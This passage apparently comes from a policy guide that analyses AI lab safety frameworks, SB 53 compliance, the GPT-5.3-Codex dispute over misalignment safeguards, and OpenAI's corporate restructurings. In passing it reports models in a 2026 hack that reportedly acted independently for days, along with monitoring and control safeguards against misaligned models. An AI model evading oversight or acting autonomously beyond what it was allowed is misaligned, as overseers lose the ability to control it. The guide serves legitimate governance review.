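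*Distillation*, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, is probably a larger gap. It can pass on much of the larger model's ability using a fraction of the computing power. If Lab A used 0.3 × 10^26 operations to distil its 1.1 × 10^26 model into a new one, the new model would probably fall below the threshold, because the Act adds up modifications to "a preceding foundation model" and a model trained from scratch isn't obviously a modification.

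OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is better here because its coverage depends on capability, not compute. It applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't address. One of its examples is a distilled model with "unexpectedly significant" gains. Read literally, that example leaves out gains OpenAI expected, though the general test would still cover them.

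Under SB 53, a model counts as a frontier model only if it is also trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many tasks. A developer could argue that its coding model wasn't designed for general output, much as xAI said that its honesty threshold didn't apply to a coding model. That would be hard to argue for most current coding models. OpenAI, for instance, advertised GPT-5.3-Codex as combining coding with general reasoning and professional knowledge.

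Capability thresholds avoid these counting problems, but they rely on tests that the developer runs itself. After the dispute over its coding model, xAI released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which Gallagher reports scored 49% on the same honesty test, just under the 50% limit. xAI may have trained a more honest model, but a reviewer who sees a score that close to the limit should ask how many versions the developer tested and whether it ran the test more than once.

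### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex is the best-documented argument about a trigger in a safety framework, and the relevant text is public. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model on February 5, 2026, OpenAI treated the model as "High" for cybersecurity. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but couldn't rule this out. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests. In one, it succeeded in 80% of the scenarios in a simulated network, compared with 53% for its predecessor.

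Under the Preparedness Framework, a High cyber rating calls for tighter security and safeguards against misuse by customers. For "large-scale internal deployment", it also calls for safeguards against *misalignment*, where a model works against its developers' intentions. The Midas Project's complaint was about the misalignment safeguards.

OpenAI answered that these safeguards apply only to models that also have *long-range autonomy*, the ability to work independently over long periods, and that this model lacked it. OpenAI had already given this answer in a note in the system card, where it wrote that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous.

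In the same pages of the card, OpenAI accepts that it monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and that this wasn't good enough for the safeguards report that internal deployment would require. Whether OpenAI kept its commitment therefore depends almost entirely on whether the duty to produce that report applied.

#### Which reading fits the text

The framework's table describes the risk at each capability level in one column and lists the required safeguards in the next. The phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appears in the risk column, where OpenAI explains that a model with strong hacking skills that can also act alone might disable the company's own controls. The safeguards column doesn't include this condition. OpenAI did write other conditions into that column, such as "for external deployment", so it could have added this one too.

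OpenAI's reading has some basis. The framework calls its safeguards "risk-specific", and staff are supposed to identify how a harm could come about before choosing safeguards against it. If the harm requires an autonomous model, a safeguard on a model that isn't autonomous would do little to prevent it. A reader who cares more about the rule's purpose than its exact words could reasonably side with OpenAI.

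An appendix makes OpenAI's reading harder to defend. It lists several ways for OpenAI to show that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient, including showing that the model lacks autonomous capability. This makes sense on the strict reading, because every High cyber model needs the safeguards and showing that a model can't act alone is one way to meet the requirement. On OpenAI's reading, only models with long-range autonomy need the safeguards, so it is hard to see when anyone could use that option. High cyber capability is the only High rating in the table that triggers misalignment safeguards. OpenAI could point out that the appendix is only illustrative and that later categories might use the option, but on the strict reading the option already has a use.

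The framework's separate table on long-range autonomy gives less support to either side. In it, OpenAI lists as a potential response that a model rated High in *any* category should have a misalignment safeguards report. This could mean that a High rating alone is enough to require the report. But then models rated High only for biology would need one too, although their own row doesn't ask for misalignment safeguards. The entry may instead assume that the model is autonomous, as OpenAI would argue.

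Overall, the strict reading fits the text better. OpenAI could have accepted it and argued that the model met the requirement because it lacked autonomy. But the appendix calls for evaluations of long-range autonomy as evidence, and OpenAI had only its proxies, including a benchmark of computer terminal tasks, and what its spokesperson described to Nolan as expert judgment within the company.

That gap matters on OpenAI's own reading too. The other evidence in the system card is mixed. Testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on hard cyber tasks over tens of hours, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios set by Irregular, an outside security lab. Roughly this sort of evidence led OpenAI to treat the model as High for cyber, because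 it couldn't rule that level out. It did not take the same approach to autonomy. If it had, the model would have needed the safeguards on either reading.

#### What regulators have done

In February, the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. After the 2026 hack, the attorney general served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued in November.

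According to the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the suit alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) also describes claims of deception about safety. Because the suit covers testing, a court could consider which safeguards OpenAI had promised for internal use. No court or regulator has publicly ruled on the February clause.

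### OpenAI's two frameworks

Three months after the dispute began, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, its legal framework under SB 53, and kept the Preparedness Framework in force. OpenAI said it kept both because the older document covers its whole approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law, while the new one applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties.

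There is a decent argument for this. If a law fines companies for breaking their promises, they have a reason to promise less. If OpenAI had to put every experimental safety practice into a legally binding document, it might stop experimenting, or at least stop publishing. Anthropic, which also keeps a separate compliance document, faces the same incentive.

Critics see the arrangement as a way to keep the promises without the liability. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that tracks OpenAI's restructuring commitments, calls the new framework a "watered-down version" of the old one. Its four main comparisons between the two vary in strength.

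At the "Critical" capability level, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified suitable safeguards. The legal framework has no equivalent requirement for dangerous models in development, and only stops OpenAI from deploying a model whose remaining risk is too high.

The critics are also right about internal use. The legal framework covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally, but covers internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. It has no equivalent of the clause at the centre of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, so if the same dispute arose today, OpenAI could say that the clause belonged to a voluntary document.

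The comparison on outside testing is weaker. Under the legal framework, OpenAI "may" seek outside input, while under the Preparedness Framework it "will" work with outside testers, but only if it decides that a model warrants it and testing is available and feasible. Finally, the critics are right that the legal framework gives a smaller role to the Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews models, though OpenAI's leadership could already overrule the group under the older Preparedness Framework.

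The legal framework is broader in some ways. It covers harms that kill more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion, while the Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The legal framework also adds harmful manipulation as a category. But unlike the Preparedness Framework, it depends on legal compute thresholds. If Lab A copied both documents, its 0.9 × 10^26 model could fall under the voluntary Preparedness Framework but outside the legal framework, which the state can enforce under SB 53.

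A voluntary document still carries some legal risk, because SB 53's ban on misleading statements also covers what a developer says outside the framework the law requires. OpenAI may be free to depart from the Preparedness Framework, but it could still violate the ban by telling the public that it hadn't.

A reviewer should also check the date on each document. Not For Private Gain reported that, as of September 2026, OpenAI hadn't updated its Preparedness Framework since April 2025. On August 18, OpenAI had promised an update after the hack and a preliminary finding that its unreleased model Astra might have Critical cyber capability. It paused some of its work on Astra, which suggests that the voluntary framework still has some influence. It later rated the model Critical, listed the protections it was using, and restarted its largest training run without updating the framework.

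Reviewers tend to pay less attention to the words that end a duty, but these can matter as much as the words that start it. The duty to halt, for example, lasts until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The framework doesn't define that standard or say where OpenAI must specify the safeguards, so OpenAI could argue that listing its protections in an announcement was enough.

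### Telling honest ambiguity from narrowing after the fact

All safety frameworks contain some unclear language, and a company that interprets an unclear sentence in its own favour isn't necessarily acting in bad faith. A reviewer usually can't see what the company intended, but can check when it adopted the interpretation, whether it published and consistently applies it, and who benefits. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute is a useful test case because these criteria don't all support the same conclusion.

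The timing counts against OpenAI, because the framework was already ten months old when the company explained the clause's intended meaning, on the day it released the first model to which the clause applied. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early commentary from before the dispute, noted in passing that cyber was the only category that triggered these safeguards, which is some evidence of how an outsider understood the document at the time.

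OpenAI does better on publication. It put its interpretation in the system card and admitted there that it had no good test for autonomy, which let critics object within days. This suggests it wasn't trying to hide the problem. But the note was on page 29, according to Gallagher, while the introduction announced that OpenAI was activating the safeguards associated with a High rating. OpenAI also promised to make its meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework, but seven months later it hadn't published a new version.

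SB 53's 30-day rule for publishing and justifying changes ought to help here, but it applies only to a "material modification", a term the Act doesn't define, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out. There is a good case for treating a new reading that removes a duty as a modification, because it has the same effect as an amendment that removes the duty. The developer would answer that it had only explained what it always meant.

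Consistency is harder for a company to fake, because it has to apply the same reading when circumstances change. In February, OpenAI said that the safeguards depended on long-range autonomy. In July, according to Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models…* (2026), the models involved in the hack had reportedly operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now, which was a fair question under OpenAI's February reading. OpenAI might say that a test isn't a "large-scale internal deployment", but the framework doesn't define that phrase either.

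The hack also led to a dispute over whether the models had reached the Critical level. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston thought that the models had plainly reached it, but acknowledged that this phrase left room for argument, because the flaws they exploited might not have been severe enough. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's specific questions about the rating, and said that it would publish a technical report after its review. A company that has adopted an interpretation in good faith should be willing to apply it to the next case, at least once the facts are known.

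Asking who benefits from an interpretation is the weakest of these tests when used alone, since companies seldom volunteer interpretations that hurt them. It is more useful to ask what the company would have had to give up under the other interpretation. The disputed safeguards were for internal use, so the strict interpretation would mainly have restricted how OpenAI's own staff used its best coding model. That would have been a real burden for a company that builds its products with that model.

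On balance, OpenAI seems to have narrowed the duty after the fact, though it did so openly and with some support in the text. Under SB 53, a developer that sincerely misread its own commitment could still have broken the law and could face civil penalties, because the Act's good-faith exception covers false or misleading statements but not the separate duty to comply with the framework.

### Wording that is harder to narrow

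It helps to define a term by its effect. A promise about who can use the model avoids arguments over whether a preview, a licence or an internal tool counts as "deployment", because whether someone can use a model is a matter of fact. Similarly, defining "frontier model" to include anything fine-tuned or distilled from a covered model removes most of the compute problems above.

Broad definitions need an exception for safety testing, because a developer can't find out what a model can do without running it. That exception then becomes the obvious way to avoid a commitment. SB 53's exception depends on the developer's "primary purpose", which an outsider can't check. Limits on the number of testers and the length of the test would be cruder but much easier to verify.

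Someone outside the company should decide doubtful cases. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and can make decisions without the group. A safety committee of the board can reverse leadership's decisions, though OpenAI hasn't publicly explained which decisions count as "safety and security" decisions under its restructuring agreements. All of these people are part of OpenAI's governance, and the staff who want to release a model report to the same leadership that appoints the group.

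An outside interpreter needs technical staff and access to confidential test results, and it could delay a release while competitors go ahead. A deadline of, say, ten working days would limit the delay. If the interpreter misses the deadline, the safeguard should stay in force until it rules. Otherwise the company could escape the safeguard by overwhelming the interpreter with paperwork.

The interpreter should publish its rulings, and the company should publish any reading of a term before acting on it. Publication makes it awkward to interpret a word differently from one model to the next. Both can withhold details that would help an attacker while still publishing the rule itself.

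Finally, when it is unclear whether a safeguard applies to a model, the developer should apply it. OpenAI already does this for some capabilities. Its legal framework describes treating models as having crossed a threshold when the company couldn't rule that out. Making this a general rule would also improve incentives. A company that can skip safeguards when in doubt gains from not having a good test, as OpenAI arguably did with long-range autonomy. Requiring safeguards in those cases gives the company a reason to build the test, because only a convincing result would exempt the model. The drawback is that some harmless models will get safeguards they don't need.

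Lab A could put most of this into two sentences:

> Lab A will let only named testers, and no more than 50 of them, use a model that may have reached threshold X, or any model derived from it, until the trust confirms that safeguard Y is working. The trust settles any doubt about what these words mean and publishes its reasons.

This clause covers staff, partners, previews and published weights without using the word "deploy". It also covers Lab B, since licensing the model to a sister company lets that company's people use it. "May have reached" puts the burden of doubt on Lab A, and "working" is harder to satisfy with a document than "in place". The clause wouldn't stop a model from escaping while the 50 testers were using it, so Lab A would need a separate rule for how it runs its tests.

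## Judging a change of corporate form: OpenAI from 2015 to 2026

Even a well-drafted clause can disappear when a company changes its corporate form. The new company gets new founding documents, and whoever writes them can leave the clause out without breaking or reinterpreting it. OpenAI has changed form twice, in 2019 and 2025, and the public record is good enough to show how a reviewer can judge such a change.

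### Comparing protections before and after

The reviewer should write down every protection under the old form, then look for each one under the new form. It helps to note who holds the protection, which document contains it and who can give it up. Each protection then gets one of four marks:

- kept, if the same people can still use it on the same decisions
- weakened, if it covers fewer decisions or has become easier to defeat
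- replaced, if a different device now does roughly the same job
- lost, if nothing does that job any more

A company's final plan should be compared with the structure that was in force before it, because almost any plan can look generous next to a much worse one that the company proposed first. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made this complaint about OpenAI's 2025 deal in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, likening the deal to talking a mugger down to half your money. The abandoned proposal is still worth recording, because comparing it with the final plan shows what outside pressure achieved.

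### The nonprofit and the capped-profit company

OpenAI began in 2015 as OpenAI, Inc., a Delaware nonprofit. Its legal purpose is to ensure that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and its articles rule out advancing "the private gain of any person", as Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* points out. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

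The founders expected to fund this with donations, but computing costs rose too fast. GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released in 2018, according to *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from OpenAI's lawyers to California's attorney general.

In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money but capped their returns. First-round investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, so a $10 million stake could return at most $1 billion. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

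The subsidiary had several other protections. Its first duty was to the OpenAI Charter, a public statement of principles, and all investors and employees signed agreements accepting this. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake in it, and only members without a stake could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI also reserved the governance of AGI for the nonprofit. Fortune (2019) reported that OpenAI's deal with Microsoft that July would make Microsoft its preferred partner for commercialising technology short of AGI.

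The profit cap was weaker than it looked, because OpenAI negotiated it separately with each investor. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, cites press reports from 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, the $1 billion limit in the example would double in about four years. OpenAI had not acknowledged the change when the post appeared. If the reports were right, OpenAI agreed to weaken the cap, in contracts the public couldn't read, before proposing to abolish it.

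### The 2023 dismissal

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and removed him as a director. The board had the legal power to do this, but almost all of OpenAI's employees supported Altman, and he soon returned to both positions. OpenAI added five new independent directors over the following months.

People disagree about why the staff took his side. A group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations that petitioned California's attorney general in April 2025 argued that employees were protecting the value of their stakes. OpenAI's lawyers called that claim outrageous and said there was no evidence for it. Whatever the motive, the episode showed that the nonprofit's strongest power depended on the staff accepting its decision. A reviewer who marks a power as "kept" should also ask whether its holder could use it and withstand the reaction.

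### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI published a plan to separate its business from the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2024). A new public benefit corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would pursue charitable work in areas such as health care and education. The nonprofit would have had no more say over AI development than any other minority shareholder. OpenAI's board explained that investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

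Five months later, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, but that it would still remove the profit caps. Altman told employees that the caps had made sense when one AGI project might dominate, but not in a world with many strong AGI companies.

Even after the reversal, the new plan let directors trade the mission off against profit, although the nonprofit could appoint all of them. The old subsidiary's operating agreement had put the mission first, but Not For Private Gain pointed out in a letter that month that the new company's directors wouldn't have to do so unless its charter required it.

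### What charity law protected

A charity's assets must keep serving its charitable purpose. The charity can exchange them, but it should get fair value, since otherwise private people end up with charitable money. In *Lynch v. Spilman*, a 1967 California case that the petitioners cited, a nonprofit had allegedly handed assets to its own members for nothing. OpenAI's lawyers replied that OpenAI had done nothing similar. When the nonprofit moved assets into the subsidiary in 2019, it received a stake in return, at a price based on an independent valuation.

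State attorneys general act for the public in a deal like OpenAI's because the public can't vote on it. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general also supervises charities from other states that do business or hold assets in California. Delaware began its review in October 2024 and hired its own financial adviser, Moelis & Company.

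The petitioners' main precedent came from the 1990s, when nonprofit health providers converted into for-profit companies and attorneys general intervened. The petitioners wanted the state to value OpenAI's charitable assets properly and transfer them to charities independent of the company. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the nonprofit wasn't converting, because it would continue to exist and control the business. They also argued that the health cases had relied on a California statute about health facilities that didn't apply to OpenAI.

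The second answer shows a gap in the law, since no equivalent statute covers AI developers. The first also helps explain why OpenAI gained from leaving the nonprofit in control. If a charity sells its whole business, someone has to value everything it gives up, including control, but a charity that keeps control can argue that it has sold nothing.

#### Why control became negotiable

Financial advisers can estimate what shares are worth, but no formula determines how much control a charity must keep over its subsidiary. Not For Private Gain argued that giving up control would breach the directors' duty to the nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI argued that its plans served the mission. A court could have decided the question, but the attorneys general might have lost, and a long case could have been expensive for OpenAI because some of its funding depended on restructuring soon.

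Instead, the two attorneys general settled in October 2025, agreeing not to object to the restructuring in return for 20 concessions. OpenAI's plan of the previous December had called nonprofit control into question, and the talks determined how much of that control the nonprofit kept.

Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the attorney general and OpenAI can end the agreement at any time if both consent in writing, so a future attorney general who wanted to please the company could release it. The memorandum doesn't require a court's approval or a public hearing first.

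### The terms of the 2025 recapitalisation

OpenAI completed the deal on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received a 26% stake in the company, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received a *warrant*, which gives it the right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

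#### Appointing and removing directors

The Foundation controls the company through a separate type of share, Class N common stock, which only it holds. As long as it keeps this stock, it alone appoints the company's directors.

Both attorneys general describe the Foundation's power to appoint directors as "sole", but neither uses that word for its power to remove them. The difference matters because the company's charter lets other shareholders remove directors too. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), this takes a two-thirds shareholder vote, and the other shareholders can remove at most a third of the board in any 12 months.

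Shareholders would currently find it hard to remove a director if the Foundation voted against the removal. If votes match the stakes above, the other shareholders hold 74% of the votes and would need 66.7% of the total, or about nine in ten of their own shares. They couldn't reach that without Microsoft. If the Foundation's stake fell to 15%, about 78% of the other shares would be enough. The Foundation would still choose the replacements, so shareholders couldn't install their own candidates, but a director who expected to lose such a vote might become more cautious about opposing them.

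The rule for dismissing the chief executive also changed. Dismissal used to take a simple majority of the nonprofit's board. It now takes two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors, according to evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, reported in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). On the boards as they stood at closing, that meant four of six directors instead of five of eight, so the higher threshold by itself made little difference. Moving the decision from the charity to the company mattered more. To repeat the 2023 dismissal against the company board's wishes, the Foundation would have to replace some of that board's members and then rely on the new ones to act.

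#### Consent rights

The Foundation must also agree in writing before the company does any of the following:

- changes its stated mission or its corporate governance guidelines
- sells material assets or goes through a "deemed liquidation event", a term that charters usually define to include mergers in which the owners lose control
- issues more Class N stock
- creates new stock that can vote on directors, with an exception for some Class B stock, such as shares it issues to make acquisitions
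- changes its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder

The last of these covers changes made "by way of merger or otherwise". Without those words, the company might have argued that a merger had replaced the charter without amending it.

The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the mission or a cut in its Class N rights. The attorney general can hire experts to review the proposal at the Foundation's expense, but has no right under the memorandum to veto it. An attorney general who objected would probably have to go to court within those 21 days.

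The Foundation can also give up its Class N stock. The memorandum leaves that decision to the Foundation's board and doesn't list it among the events that require notice. Giving up the stock would presumably count as a change of control, which does require notice, but listing it explicitly would have removed the doubt.

#### Safety decisions

The new company's charter partly fills the gap that critics identified in May 2025. Its directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide "safety and security issues". They can balance the two on all other issues.

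The Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release, remains part of the Foundation. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't be a director of the company, but he may attend its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. He testified in Musk's case that the committee had formally asked for delays twice.

The Foundation and the company can amend the contract that gives the committee its approval right. They must send any material changes to the attorney general, but they don't need the attorney general's approval. The Foundation must also give notice before any material change to the committee's authority. Under these terms, it would be hard to weaken the committee secretly but not very hard to do so openly.

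### What OpenAI kept and lost

The table compares the final terms with the structure that OpenAI used from 2019 to 2025.

| Protection | 2019 to 2025 | After October 2025 | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | On all decisions | On safety and security decisions only | Weakened |
| Nonprofit controls the business | Its board manages the subsidiary | It appoints the company's board and must approve certain decisions | Weakened |
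| Nonprofit can dismiss the chief executive | By a simple majority of its board | Only through the company's board | Weakened |
| Nonprofit can halt a release | Through its safety committee | Through the same committee, now backed by a contract and two state agreements | Kept |
| Cap on investors' returns | 100 times for the first round, negotiated later | None | Lost |
| Nonprofit's share of large profits | Everything above the caps | 26% of the shares, plus the warrant | Replaced |
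| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No special right | Lost |
| Promise to stop competing and assist a safer project close to AGI | In the Charter, which the subsidiary had to put first | In the Charter, but not in the company's founding certificate | Weakened |
| Limits on directors' conflicts of interest | Only members without a stake vote on conflicts | Most directors must be independent, as the company's board judges it | Replaced |
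| State oversight | Over a charity that managed the business | Over the charity's remaining powers and the 20 concessions | Replaced |

The result looks much better than the December 2024 plan, which would have ended the mission's priority, nonprofit control and nearly all state oversight.

The loss of AGI governance also changed Microsoft's rights, which would previously have ended once OpenAI declared that it had built AGI. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that Microsoft now has access to OpenAI's models through 2032, including any human-level AI, and that an independent panel must verify a declaration of AGI. So the nonprofit can no longer keep AGI off the market simply by excluding it from Microsoft's licence.

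Whether a protection survived depended heavily on which document it was in. The mission was in the nonprofit's certificate, which the attorneys general enforce, and it survived word for word. The mission's priority over profit was in the subsidiary's operating agreement, and the profit caps were in deals with investors. When OpenAI replaced the subsidiary, those protections survived only to the extent that someone negotiated to keep them. OpenAI had warned in 2019 that it might "update our implementation as the world changes".

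Lab A faces the same risk. If its promise about threshold X is only in its operating agreement, a conversion could remove the promise along with the agreement. The trust must consent to changes to the sentence containing the promise, but Lab A could argue that replacing the whole document isn't such a change. A reviewer should check whether the trust must also consent to a conversion.

### Was the exchange fair?

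OpenAI defends its restructuring by pointing to the cost of competing. In their May 2025 letter, OpenAI's lawyers noted that Google had committed $75 billion to AI that year and that Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion. They wrote that many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because of its unusual structure, and that those who agreed had made restructuring a condition. OpenAI's argument is that if it fell behind, companies without a charitable mission would build AGI instead.

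The deal also gave the nonprofit wealth that it could use soon. Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation now had a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives, and announced a $25 billion commitment to health research and AI resilience. Under the old structure, the nonprofit would have received most of its potential wealth only if profits were large enough for investors to reach their caps.

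Mowshowitz calls the deal expropriation and puts the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion, possibly more than $500 billion. He argues that most of OpenAI's potential profit lies in scenarios where it is hugely successful, and that the profit caps would have sent most of the profit in those scenarios to the nonprofit.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on that. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by the finance columnist Matt Levine that the old caps reached about $272 billion in total. Suppose that this was the most investors and employees could ever receive, and ignore the warrant and the nonprofit's small capped stake:

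| Total eventually paid out | Nonprofit's share with the old caps | Foundation's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion |
| $368 billion | About $96 billion | About $96 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $260 billion |

On these assumptions, the Foundation does better under the new deal if OpenAI pays out less than about $368 billion, and much worse if it pays out far more. The break-even point is probably higher, because Mowshowitz thinks Levine's estimate was too low and OpenAI has raised more money since. The calculation also assumes that OpenAI would have been equally successful with the caps, which its lawyers dispute.

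Mowshowitz has a good reply to the argument about capital, which is that OpenAI may have needed to offer new investors uncapped shares, but it didn't have to remove the caps on investments it had already received. Investors who had bought in at a valuation below $200 billion were also unlikely to want their money back when the company was worth $500 billion. OpenAI's best answer is that its recent investors had been promised a new structure and Microsoft had bargaining power. That may explain why OpenAI removed the caps, but it doesn't show that the charity got fair value for doing so.

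Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because OpenAI hasn't published the details of the old caps or the number of shares the warrant would provide. Delaware's adviser presumably saw more. California's memorandum relied partly on OpenAI's own statement that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit.

Not For Private Gain took a position between the two. It judged the restructuring contrary to the charitable mission, but also "a substantial improvement" on the first plan, mainly because of the safety terms. Mowshowitz also opposed the restructuring as a whole, but he was reasonably happy with the control rights and thought they could matter more than the money if the rights lasted.

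However, the financial terms can conflict with the safety terms. Not For Private Gain warned that the warrant rewards the Foundation for very fast growth, which could bias its safety committee towards releasing models. The old structure had a similar problem, because the nonprofit received little until profits exceeded the caps.

### What the deal left unresolved

#### The two boards

At closing, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. OpenAI says that this overlap avoids fragmented governance. It would also allow the same seven people to approve a sale as directors of the company and then consent to it as directors of the Foundation. They owe different duties in the two roles, and the attorneys general require annual training on the difference. However, the company's chief compliance officer helps provide that training.

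Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That goes a bit far, because the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in 2023, but his reinstatement within days supports Weissman's broader point.

The agreements required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. Not For Private Gain reported in September 2026 that this had not yet happened. Even two separate directors would be a small minority. If most of the others are loyal to the company first, the Class N stock may mainly entrench those directors against large shareholders and hostile bidders.

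#### The scope of "safety and security"

Neither the company's charter nor the memorandum defines the trigger term "safety and security". The memorandum refers to the committee's powers over "model development and deployment", which are set out in a September 2024 board document that OpenAI hasn't published.

Suppose the company wants to cut a model's testing from six weeks to two so that it can launch before a rival. If the cut counts as a safety decision, directors may consider only the mission and the committee can refuse it, but if it counts as a business decision about launch dates, directors may weigh the profits from launching first. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the Midas Project expected OpenAI to try to classify matters such as deployment timelines and the allocation of computing power as business decisions.

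The committee's power to halt releases partly solves this problem, since the committee could block the early launch whatever the company called the decision. That power offers less protection against decisions that don't lead directly to a release. A decision to give safety researchers less computing power, for example, might never reach the committee. A better clause would let the committee decide which matters fall within its authority.

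#### Control without equity

The Foundation's Class N stock is separate from its 26% stake. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, warn investors that the Foundation could sell its whole stake and still control the board. They belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic groups.

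This separation has an advantage for safety, because a Foundation with no shares would lose no money by halting a profitable release. It could also sell stock to fund its charitable work without giving up its power to appoint directors. But once it had sold all its shares, it would have no votes to stop two-thirds of the shareholders from removing up to a third of the board each year. If the Foundation plans to sell shares, it should first try to remove that shareholder power from the charter.

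#### A public offering

In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a public share offering. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the company was by then worth $852 billion and hadn't decided when to list. A listing wouldn't by itself end the Foundation's control, because the Class N stock can stay in place while the public buys other shares.

The risk in a public listing is that bankers or large investors could ask OpenAI to simplify its share classes, narrow the safety committee's contract or give public shareholders more say over directors. The Foundation could refuse most of these requests, but its board is largely made up of the people who would negotiate the offering for the company. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights will survive a listing.

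When OpenAI publishes its offering documents, a reviewer should repeat the comparison against both the 2025 and the 2019 terms. The first comparison will show whether the listing itself weakens anything, and the second will show the total change since 2019, which is easy to miss if each restructuring is judged only against the previous one.

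## Checking who can override a special share, a trust or public benefit status

The OpenAI Foundation controls its company through a single class of shares, so its control lasts only while nobody else can cancel or bypass that class. The same is true of any *mission lock*, a legal device intended to stop owners or managers from changing a company's purpose. Someone can nearly always undo a mission lock, so a reviewer needs to find out who can do so and how many people must agree.

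### What to look up

1. Find the document that creates the lock. It may be the charter, a contract, a trust agreement or a statute.
2. Read its amendment clause. If the lock depends on two documents, read both, because changing either may be enough.
3. Note who votes on a change and what majority they need, then count the votes those people hold.
4. Check whether the lock survives a merger or a conversion to another legal form.
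5. List anything that ends the lock without a vote, such as an expiry date or a founder's departure.

A founder with 60% of the votes needs only one in six of the remaining votes to reach a two-thirds majority. It is easy to miss this by assuming that a large majority is safe and skipping the count in step 3.

### Public benefit status

Public benefit corporation (PBC) status is the weakest of these locks, because the shareholders it is supposed to restrain can vote to drop it. In Delaware, where most large US companies incorporate, section 363 of the corporation statute used to make this fairly hard. Legislators made it easier to become a PBC in 2015 and again in 2020, mainly to encourage more companies to adopt the form, and in 2020 they also made it easier to stop being one:

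| Period | Vote to become a PBC | Vote to stop being one |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2015 | 90% | Two-thirds |
| 2015 to 2020 | Two-thirds | Two-thirds |
| Since 2020 | Simple majority, unless the charter requires more | Simple majority, unless the charter requires more |

The percentages are of all outstanding votes, so not voting has the same effect as voting against the change. The board also has to approve the change before shareholders vote. The old two-thirds rule, repealed in 2020, also covered mergers that would turn a PBC's shares into shares of an ordinary company.

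Suppose Lab A is a Delaware PBC and its founder holds 55% of the votes. Before 2020, the founder would have needed about a quarter of the other shareholders' votes to drop its public benefit status. Today the founder needs only the board's agreement. Lab A can restore the old protection by writing a two-thirds vote requirement into its charter. Under Delaware law, shareholders could then repeal that requirement only by the same two-thirds vote.

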